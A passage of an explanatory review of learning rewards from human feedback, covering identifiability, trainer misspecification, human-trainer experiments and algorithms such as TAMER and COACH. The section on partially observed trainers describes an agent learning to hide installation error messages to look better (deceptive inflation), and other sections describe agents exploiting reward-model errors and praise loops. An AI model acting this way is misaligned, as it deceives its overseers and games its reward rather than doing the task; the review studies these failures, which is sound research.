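"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that the learner needs normative assumptions, which say what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made an error. For example, assuming that trainers are right more often than wrong would rule out the explanation that they want the opposite of what their feedback favors. The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption of this kind.

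In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a model of a person must be to infer reward from their demonstrations. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. More hopefully, they also prove that if behaviour responds smoothly to reward, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person. Roughly, this condition means that making chocolate more rewarding must never cause someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. They found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

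The kind of error a person makes also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. A learner that assumes people make only random errors infers that the two rewards are similar in size. In the simulations, wrong assumptions about how a person errs did much more harm than the errors themselves. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a learner that is wrong about which options a person could choose from or evaluate. In the extreme case, the learner updates strongly towards the opposite of the person's true reward.

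A task expert probably makes fewer systematic errors, so the usual model fits her better. However, her feedback can't prove that she is an expert, so someone still has to build that assumption into the algorithm.

### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions still fit the feedback when the model of feedback is exactly right and the data are unlimited. If trainers compare whole runs according to the Bradley–Terry model, their choices determine the return of each run up to a constant. The rewards for single steps are determined only up to potential-based shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach remain unknown. This ambiguity is harmless if the agent only needs the best policy in the same environment, because all the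 remaining reward functions have the same best policy there. The constant-shift problem in the corridor doesn't arise here, because the runs can have different lengths.

An expert trainer who never makes mistakes can reveal less about the reward than a novice whose choices are noisy. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one wins 1.1 or loses 1 with equal probability. Taking the risk is worth 0.05 on average, but it would be worth −0.05 if the win were only 0.9. An expert who consistently judges clips of the outcomes by summed reward ranks the win first, then the safe action, then the loss in both cases. A novice who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the win over the safe clip 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so enough comparisons would distinguish the two cases. This advantage disappears if the novice's noise doesn't have the assumed form, and the experimenter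 could instead ask the expert directly whether the gamble is worth taking.

The other exception is a change of environment. Suppose an action leads to a dry floor or a wet floor with equal probability, and the true rewards are +1 for dry and −1 for wet. Swapping the two rewards leaves the action's average at 0. In a new building where the action leads to a wet floor 90% of the time, its true average is −0.8, but the swapped rewards give +0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if feedback depends only on the expected returns of actions, the learned reward can be essentially anything wherever the new environment behaves differently. Their result covers demonstrations, and the same reasoning applies to comparisons based on regret, which identified the best policy in the corridor. Comparing a clip of a dry floor with a clip of a wet one by summed reward would show which outcome has the higher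 reward.

More feedback of the same kind never removes these ambiguities, because the results already assume unlimited data. Combining different kinds of feedback can help if they leave different ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, which makes feedback from several environments more promising.

### Trainers who see only part of what happens

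A trainer may also give feedback on something that didn't happen. In one early experiment, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a trainer who sees part of each run, forms a belief about the rest and judges the run by its expected return under that belief.

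One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −10 and skipping the installation 0. Installing openly is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. When the trainer sees an empty log, she assigns a 10% chance to a hidden failure and 90% to a skipped installation, so she values the log at −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, and the agent learns to hide them. With these numbers, it would learn to install openly only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

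Too much suspicion causes a different failure. In another example, a successful installation normally prints nothing. If the trainer doubts that silence means success, the agent learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the trainer's partial view leads the agent to learn a suboptimal policy that looks better to her than the optimal one, the learned policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view. The result holds even with infinitely many comparisons, so collecting more doesn't help.

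The paper proposes building the trainer's beliefs into the learner. In four toy cases with simulated trainers, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while the modified one found it in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. Even with a perfect model of the trainer's beliefs, some ambiguity about what the trainer wants can remain. For example, a successful software installation looks the same to the trainer whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the feedback reveals only an average value for the two cases.

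In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". If the learner knows that the trainer believed this, it can credit grasping instead of hovering. Lang and Forré treat limited competence the same way as limited observation, because someone who has read every line of a proof may still be wrong about whether it is correct. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the trainer's beliefs distinguish all the combinations of features that can occur. The work is theoretical, and they only sketch how an AI model might supply the beliefs in practice.

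Task expertise helps directly with this limit. A system administrator knows what an empty log might mean, and a mathematician can find the gap in a proof. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a case in which evaluators misjudged a language model trained with a reward model fitted to human preferences. The language model seemed to them to have improved by 9.4 points, but its true score had fallen by 1.8.

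### Pooling trainers who differ

When several trainers give feedback, most methods fit one reward model to all of it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, with a value of −1, while the other 20% value it at +20. The average value of mentioning the grant is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But if each user picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the choices go against mentioning it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives the answer without the grant a reward that is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

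Random slips in people's choices reveal a little about how strongly they feel. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, the high-income users choose the grant 27% of the time and the minority almost always choose it. The grant then gets about 42% of all choices and still loses. If the nuisance were worth only −0.5, the grant would narrowly win, with 50.2%. However, the minority can never contribute more than 20 percentage points, even if the grant were worth 2,000 to them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a method achieves. It finds that the bounds on this ratio are much less pessimistic when choices are noisy than when they are consistent.

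With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders them by their average chance of winning a comparison. The result assumes that every pair appears equally often. Suppose 60% of trainers rank three answers ABC, from best to worst, and 40% rank them BCA. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so B gets the highest score, with an average of 70%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head. If the experimenter had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won.

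Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ordering is still correct if people's disagreements have the same spread for every option, but the grant violates this condition. Numerical ratings would in principle reveal the average, but only if users meant the same thing by a rating of 10, and they would give more influence to people with extreme preferences.

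They propose making the reward model predict a range of scores for each option, which shows where trainers disagree. They tested this on chatbot data where some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. A model that ranked answers by the low end of the predicted range preferred it for 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This works when caution is the right response to disagreement, which isn't obviously true of the grant.

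*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that anonymous choices between pairs can't reveal the mix of preferences among trainers, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. Recording who gave each answer would allow separate reward models, but it means collecting a different kind of data. Using expert trainers doesn't solve the problem, because two experts can want different things. Hiring only experts may make the feedback more consistent by leaving out other people's preferences.

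### Small errors that produce bad policies

A reward model can be accurate on average and still train a bad policy. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible behaviours, equally common in the training data. The reward model correctly gives 999 of them a score of 1, but gives the last one a score of 2 when its true value is 0. The average error is only 0.002, yet an agent that maximises the score will always choose the worst behaviour. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training changes what the agent does, and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

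Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the resulting policy as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

where $r(z)$ is the score of behaviour $z$ and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, λ = 1 raises the frequency of the bad behaviour from 0.1% to 0.27%, which hardly matters. With λ = 0.1, the frequency is 96%. A strong penalty therefore contains the error, but it also holds back real improvements.

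Accuracy can also overstate a reward model's usefulness because it ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives them nearly equal scores, because the policy then gets only small updates. In the paper's experiments, a less accurate model with more widely spread scores sometimes trained language models better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that scoring mediocre answers too low can speed up training, because otherwise the policy may get stuck on them. The effect of an error depends on how it steers the policy, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

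More data can fix this problem if it covers the right behaviour. Once the agent in the example always chooses the bad behaviour, a few new labels would expose the error. More labels on the original mixture would be much less efficient, since only one in a thousand would concern the mistake, and a larger set of behaviours could hide a rarer mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists determining when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward model among the field's most important open problems. A task expert can label each clip correctly without reducing this risk, because the error concerns behaviour she was hardly ever shown. Knowledge of reinforcement learning is more useful, because a trainer who expects the agent to exploit errors will check what it does when its score suddenly rises, while one without that knowledge may take the higher score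 as a sign that the training has worked.

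## Experiments on how people reward and punish

Every model of feedback is a guess about how people use a reward button. Researchers have tested these guesses since the mid-2000s, mostly by asking people to train a simple agent in a small game and recording every reward they give. Almost any adult can see the right move in these games, so training rarely fails because the trainer doesn't understand the task.

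### Praise, blame and hints

In the video game Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained Sophie by dragging the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action from experience, with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. The trainers' pay depended on how well Sophie then baked without help, and 17 of the 18 succeeded in teaching Sophie to bake the cake.

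On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Knox and Stone, citing a 2008 account by Thomaz and Breazeal, report that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when performance was generally worst. Praise for Sophie's improvement therefore does not seem to fully explain the pattern. Knox and Stone found the same pattern in their own earlier data, from 27 people who had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

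Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for why trainers favor reward over punishment. Trainers may treat the agent as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from praise. Or they may give up on punishment because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it. In the second case, the bias would come partly from the software and might disappear with a more responsive agent.

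People don't favour praise in every setting. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 39 people judged every possible move in a small grid, and their average response was almost exactly neutral. They had to respond to every move, and each move came from a different learner, whereas trainers in the earlier studies watched one learner over a whole session and could stay silent when it did something wrong. The positive bias is therefore still well supported for live training.

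Sophie's trainers also appear to have used rewards to suggest future actions, which the algorithm could not represent. They could click on an object before sending a reward to show that the reward was about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. Because an empty bowl on the shelf gave them nothing to praise, Thomaz and colleagues conclude that the trainers meant "use this next". The algorithm ignored the object and credited the reward to Sophie's last action.

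Many trainers noticed that the object rewards had no special effect and stopped using them. They also gave rewards more often as training went on, because they saw from Sophie's behavior that the feedback was working, even though improvement came in sudden jumps. Unfortunately, Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

### Reinforcement or communication

A reward can be an incentive, which the learner tries to collect as much of as possible, or a message that the action was correct. Ho and colleagues call the first "feedback as reinforcement" and the second "feedback as communication". Both lead to the same behaviour if the task is to press a lever once, but the behaviour differs when the learner can go back and earn the same praise again.

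The dog-training task of Ho and colleagues uses a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right. The other four squares are a garden that it must avoid. A reward-maximising dog adds up the feedback it expects to receive. An action-signalling dog instead asks which target policy, π*, would best explain the feedback so far:

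$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_t P(f_t \mid s_t, a_t, \pi^*)$$

where $f_t$ is the feedback for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Suppose the dog initially thinks that "up" and "right" are equally likely to be correct from the starting square, and expects praise for 90% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. One praise for going up raises its confidence in "up" from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. Further praise adds almost nothing, so the dog has no reason to go back for more. A positive circuit, which traps a reward-maximising learner, does no harm to this one.

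The 39 participants in the first experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They watched 24 different dogs make one move each and responded with a slider that ran from an electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 thought it would accept two scoldings to get two praises. Ho and colleagues used these answers to decide whether each trainer would consider a loop through the garden worthwhile for the dog.

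By this measure, 36 of the 39 produced at least one positive circuit. One such circuit goes up, up, right, down, down and left. Leaving the garden counts as correct, so four of these steps are correct and two are wrong. A trainer who praises and scolds with equal force therefore gives the dog a net positive reward each time it completes the circuit. With each response scored from −1 to 1, the average total for this circuit was +1.20.

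The labels on the slider made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could give only physical feedback, such as a shock or a rub, and half could give only verbal feedback. Positive circuits appeared in the responses of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

The participants used two main styles of feedback. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path square, even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this second style, which they call state training. They suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the rest. The other eight participants fell into smaller groups. A learner that treats all praise as "that was the right action" would therefore also misinterpret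 feedback from many trainers, though less badly than one that is built to collect praise.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer communication. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If the student wrote them only to earn praise, he should stop once the mentor no longer reads his work, but he can carry on if he took the praise as information about good writing. Users who want an agent to keep doing a task after they stop supervising it likewise need it to treat their feedback as information.

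### Feedback that depends on how the learner has been doing

Both kinds of dog learn as if a given move always earns the same feedback from a given trainer. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in their second experiment, in which 37 people each trained one dog for eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance to show improvement, but the participants believed they were teaching it. Their daily ratings of the dog's ability closely matched its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95.

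Praise for the same correct steps declined as the dog improved but did not disappear. On the last day, after two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop and earned an average total of +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the total was 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Trainers may therefore remove some of the incentive to loop by losing interest in routine success. But this takes a long run of good behaviour, and a reward-maximising learner may start looping before then.

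Declining praise could also mean the trainers were tired or bored. MacGlashan and colleagues ruled this out as the whole explanation by testing whether feedback changed sign. They told each participant on Mechanical Turk that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal without crossing green squares. The bad dog walked straight through the squares, the alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After two rounds of the behaviour they had been led to expect, all participants saw the dog take the long route.

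The first step of that third round was the same for everyone, but the feedback was not. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average responses were:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Such policy-dependent feedback undermines any method that fits a single reward to each action in each state. Suppose a trainer gives +9.8 for a step while the dog is performing badly and −10.8 for the same step once the dog is performing well. A reward model that averages the two learns a value of −0.5, which is close to neutral even though the trainer had a clear opinion both times.

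MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles an advantage, and they built a learning algorithm called COACH on that idea. The experiment only partly supports it. If the alright dog always takes the long route, its first step along that route is neither better nor worse than usual, so the step's advantage is zero. Trainers still punished the dog, with average feedback of −18.3. They punished it at least as much as they punished a good dog that got worse, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. People may combine two standards, how the learner usually behaves and how it ought to behave, and lose patience when a mediocre learner fails to improve.

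### Training a learner that maximises reward

If people notice how a learner is doing, they might also notice that it is exploiting their praise and change their feedback. Ho and colleagues tested this in their third set of experiments, three studies with 180 people each. Every participant trained one of six learners for ten simulated days of up to ten steps each. Four of the learners maximised reward and two treated feedback as a signal. In the first study the learner was a dog that made a random move 20% of the time. In the second the dog made no random moves, and in the third the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

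Participants taught all six learners to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably learned to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners typically kept collecting praise on the path instead of entering the house. All six kinds of learner eventually succeeded with simulated trainers that rewarded only the final step into the house and punished entering the garden or walking backwards, so the task was possible in the time available.

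People did not discover this strategy. Ho and colleagues found no evidence that trainers reduced their praise for intermediate steps faster when the learner was exploiting it. In the first study, trainers even gave slightly more praise to the reward-maximising learners that planned ahead, which exploited it best. These learners were also harder to train than those that learned by trial and error.

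Ho and colleagues conclude that people intend their feedback as communication and persist with it even when it fails. Some participants may instead have intended to give incentives but not known how to repair them. They had only ten short days to diagnose a loop, and nobody told them how the learner worked. Under either explanation, the algorithm should not maximise the numbers it receives. A short lesson on incentives could fix a lack of skill, but a trainer who is trying to communicate might be better served by a different algorithm.

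### Changing the discount factor

Knox and Stone approached the same problem by varying how heavily the agent weighted future reward. They fitted a reward model to the feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car, then trained new agents on each model with various discount factors (γ). All 19 models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, with the car never reaching the top within the 400 steps allowed, and 18 of the 19 also did so at γ = 0.99. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was doing well on the algorithm's objective even though it failed the task the trainers wanted it to learn.

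This test was unfair to the trainers because they had given their feedback to an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0, which responded only to immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also valued future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live study in which people on Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to reach water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The 42 people left after exclusions each trained a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

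Success fell as the discount factor rose. The drop from γ = 0 was not statistically significant at γ = 0.7 but was by γ = 0.9. Knox and Stone checked the 42 fitted reward models for loops and found a positive circuit in 35 of them.

The balance of praise and punishment also changed with γ. All the trainers at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave mostly negative reward. At least one trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. This looks like the adaptation that Ho and colleagues failed to find, but a simpler possible cause is that a robot that wanders in circles gives its trainer more to punish. Even with this shift, half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward created a positive circuit.

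The next study made the task endless by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water. In principle, a general tendency to praise then does no harm. For example, at γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every policy's return by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

The repair worked in an experiment with 107 trainers after exclusions. Success no longer depended noticeably on the discount factor as long as it was below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first consistently successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human reward.

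The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the goal. Knox and Stone tested the agents that had reached the water five times by starting them from each of ten squares outside the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with one agent each at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 and none at the lower settings. An agent with γ = 0 learns which move to make in each square, so it has learned little that helps when a move becomes impossible.

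One of the repair's two limits is that it cannot correct every style of feedback. Suppose a trainer praises every step onto a path square equally, as in state training. If entering the house earns no more than any other step, pacing along the path earns as much reward as finishing, even in an endless task. The trainer has to reward the goal more than the steps towards it.

The other limit concerns the algorithm. In the maze, the agent could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large environment. Knox and Stone tried a version that mostly updated squares near the agent's current position, as many practical algorithms do. The median number of steps before the agent first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. Squares near the start became attractive because the trainer had praised moves there, while squares the agent had never considered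 kept their initial value of 0. The agent stayed near the start, so the trainer could not show it that there was anything better further on.

Adding a pit that sent the robot back to the start produced broadly similar results. But when the task ended at the goal or the pit, the agent with limited updates unexpectedly succeeded more often than the one that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that the limited agent was worse at finding the positive circuits. Ho and colleagues similarly found that their planning learners were the hardest to train. When the reward doesn't express what the trainer wants, an agent that optimises it better can be worse at learning the intended task.

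### Finer scales and unprompted feedback

A different approach is to let trainers give more detailed feedback, such as a score out of ten, instead of choosing between "good" and "bad". Developers have tended to avoid such scales because they expect the scores to be noisy. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, measured the noise by showing 90 people on Mechanical Turk 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second hundred clips were identical to the first, though participants weren't told this. Half of the participants chose between "good" and "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10.

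People who used two buttons to rate the same clip twice within about half an hour gave the same answer 76.3% of the time. Exact agreement on the eleven-point scale was 25.2%, but it rose to 77.7% when Yu and colleagues allowed a difference of two points. Even with that allowance, someone answering evenly at random would agree with themselves less often on the eleven-point scale (about 40% of the time) than with two buttons (50%).

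The average feedback of 74 of the 90 participants also shifted by more than a twentieth of the scale between the two halves, more often upwards than downwards. After correction for the number of tests, a typical person using the long scale gave significantly different feedback from 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for a typical person using two buttons. A 7 from one person may mean the same as a 5 from another, which matters for any method that pools their scores.

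The extra detail in the scores helped only after software corrected for these differences. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY that sorts a person's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group, then weights each score by how clearly it belongs to its group. They trained a separate robot policy on each person's feedback and tested each policy ten times. On a scale from −50 (worst) to 14 (best), filtered scores did better than good-or-bad feedback by 4.22 points on average and better than unfiltered scores by 5.12, so unfiltered scores did slightly worse than good-or-bad feedback.

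The timing of feedback also affects what it conveys. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put 44 people in a virtual-reality workshop, where they sorted crates beside a robot that carried the crates away. Participants gave a thumbs up or down to say whether the robot had kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. The question appeared after every third delivery for 21 participants, while the other 23 could open it whenever they liked.

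People who were prompted for feedback gave more of it, an average of 9.2 responses compared with 5.2 from those who weren't, with no clear difference in mental effort. But 93% of the prompted responses were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones. In a questionnaire afterwards, people reported how safe they had felt, and the unprompted feedback matched these reports better. There was weaker evidence that it followed how close the robot had come to hitting them.

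A person who feels uneasy when a robot passes too close may have no complaint when asked a minute later. Coroiu and colleagues note two other possible reasons for the difference. The prompt came just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robot also always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient". It ran on ordinary navigation software and did not learn from the feedback. The experiment therefore shows that unprompted feedback carried more information about how people felt, but not that a robot trained on it would behave better.

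### Small games and paid participants

Some of these results are stronger because the games were small. Training on a nine-square grid is about as easy as it can be, since the trainer can see the whole world and the dog's pacing, and the right move is obvious. If people create positive circuits there and don't remove them, they are unlikely to spot the problem more easily in a larger task. But Ho and colleagues designed their grid so that the two kinds of learner would behave differently. Their figure of 36 out of 39 therefore shows how readily people create circuits when a task allows them, not how often they do so in everyday use.

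These studies also provide little evidence about whether non-experts can judge difficult behaviour, because the right move was obvious. Anyone can see that a dog has walked into a flower bed, but it may take an engineer to see that a robot's grip is about to damage a part. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people contradicted themselves even though the robot arm's task was very simple. They would probably be less consistent in a task they found hard to follow.

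The sessions were short and the stakes were low. The virtual dog felt no shock, and participants earned a dollar or two and didn't have to live with the results of their training. The owner of a household robot would have weeks to notice that it was pacing the hall, and a reason to find out why. These experiments can't show whether such an owner would eventually learn to reward only the finished job. The stories given to participants may also have affected how they taught. People have habits for teaching dogs and children, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how people teach something explicitly described as a robot or an artificial intelligence.

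Online samples also vary. In the two maze studies by Knox and Stone, the conditions with γ = 0 were effectively identical, yet the success rates differed. The difference was small enough to be chance, but Knox and Stone also considered that the second sample might have been less capable. Of the 20 studies with physical robots that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, ten had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not represent the people who would use the robots. In their own experiment, all the participants worked at the two sites of the research institute that ran it.

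None of these experiments compared trainers who knew reinforcement learning with trainers who did not. Sophie's trainers rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so some of them were not novices. The results show that ordinary feedback misleads a reward-maximising learner, but not how much it would help if trainers knew reinforcement learning.

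## Algorithms built for human praise and criticism, and who trained them

Ordinary human feedback misleads a learner that tries to maximize it, so several research groups have built algorithms that use it differently. TAMER predicts how much the trainer will approve of each action. Policy Shaping and SABL treat feedback as evidence about which action is right. COACH treats it as the action's advantage. All four are meant to let people without technical training teach agents, so it matters who gave the feedback in the experiments.

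### TAMER and reaction time

A TAMER agent keeps a prediction, Ĥ(s, a), of the feedback its trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. After a key press worth $h$, the software computes the error

$$h - \hat{H}(s, a)$$

and moves the prediction a small part of the way towards $h$. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores all later feedback, which is why Knox and Stone begin their recipe for turning an ordinary learning algorithm into TAMER by setting γ to 0.

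If the trainer presses nothing, the agent doesn't change its prediction, because she may be distracted, or she may have been satisfied and left. The agent also doesn't need to try random actions. Each punishment lowers the prediction for an action until another action has a higher one, and the agent then tries that action. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know about a better action. A trainer who is content with mediocre play may never see the better action.

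Reaction time complicates the update. A Tetris agent makes less than one move per second, so the trainer can judge each placement before the next. The simulated car in the hill-climbing task acts about every 150 milliseconds, and it has already done something else by the time its trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit for a press among recent steps, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. A step that began $t_2$ seconds before the press and ended $t_1$ seconds before it gets a share of

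$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ is an assumed distribution of reaction times. For the car, they took every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to be equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because they assume nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

The best way to distribute credit for feedback over past actions depends on what the trainer is judging. Knox and Stone designed TAMER for people who judge actions, but the bowling trainers in *Deep TAMER* were judging outcomes. They tended to wait for the pins to fall, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. A distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested would have given only about 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. Agents learned better when the experimenters spread the credit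 evenly over about four seconds.

Deep TAMER replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network that takes the game screen as its input. Such networks usually need far more data than one person can supply, so the experimenters first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress screens from random play. They also stored every feedback signal and updated the model from these every 10 steps, although trainers typically gave a new signal only every 25. When nine people trained the original linear version on the same screens, their agents learned no useful policy, probably more because of the linear model than because of the trainers.

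### Feedback as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, turn labels of "right" and "wrong" into a probability that an action is the right one. They assume that each label is correct with probability $C$. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C$ = 0.8, one net "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. Positive circuits therefore do no harm, as with the dog that treated praise as a signal. With $C$ = 0.5, the labels are random, so the probability stays at 50% however many the trainer gives.

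The formula assumes that a trainer's mistakes are independent, but a person who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again, as Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. If a trainer calls a good move "wrong" three times, the formula gives it less than a 2% chance of being right, even though the second and third labels may have added no information.

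Policy Shaping agents also learn from a programmed reward. For each action, the software multiplies the probability from the labels by the probability the agent has estimated from its own experience. Suppose the agent's experience gives left a probability of 60% and right 40%, while the labels give left 20% and right 80%. The products are 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right, so the agent goes right 73% of the time. The programmed reward makes the trainer's job easier because it can eventually correct her mistakes. However, Policy Shaping can't show that people can teach without a reward function, since it already uses one.

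SABL also treats a trainer's silence as evidence, because some trainers praise good moves and ignore bad ones, while others respond only to mistakes. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct moves, and stays silent after the other 20% and after 90% of wrong moves. If the agent initially considers a move equally likely to be right or wrong, silence should lower the chance that it was right to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. Silence from a trainer who mostly punishes errors would instead suggest that the move was right. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* introduced two algorithms built on this idea, one of which estimates the trainer's habits as it learns. In user studies, people used a variety of strategies. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, criticise earlier work for assuming that all trainers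 give feedback in the same way.

### Feedback as an advantage

COACH uses neither predicted approval nor a probability that an action is right. It changes the policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues give the update as

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s, a)}{\pi(s, a)}$$

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $f$ is the trainer's feedback, and α sets the size of the change. The fraction is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, so praise moves the policy in that direction and criticism moves it the opposite way.

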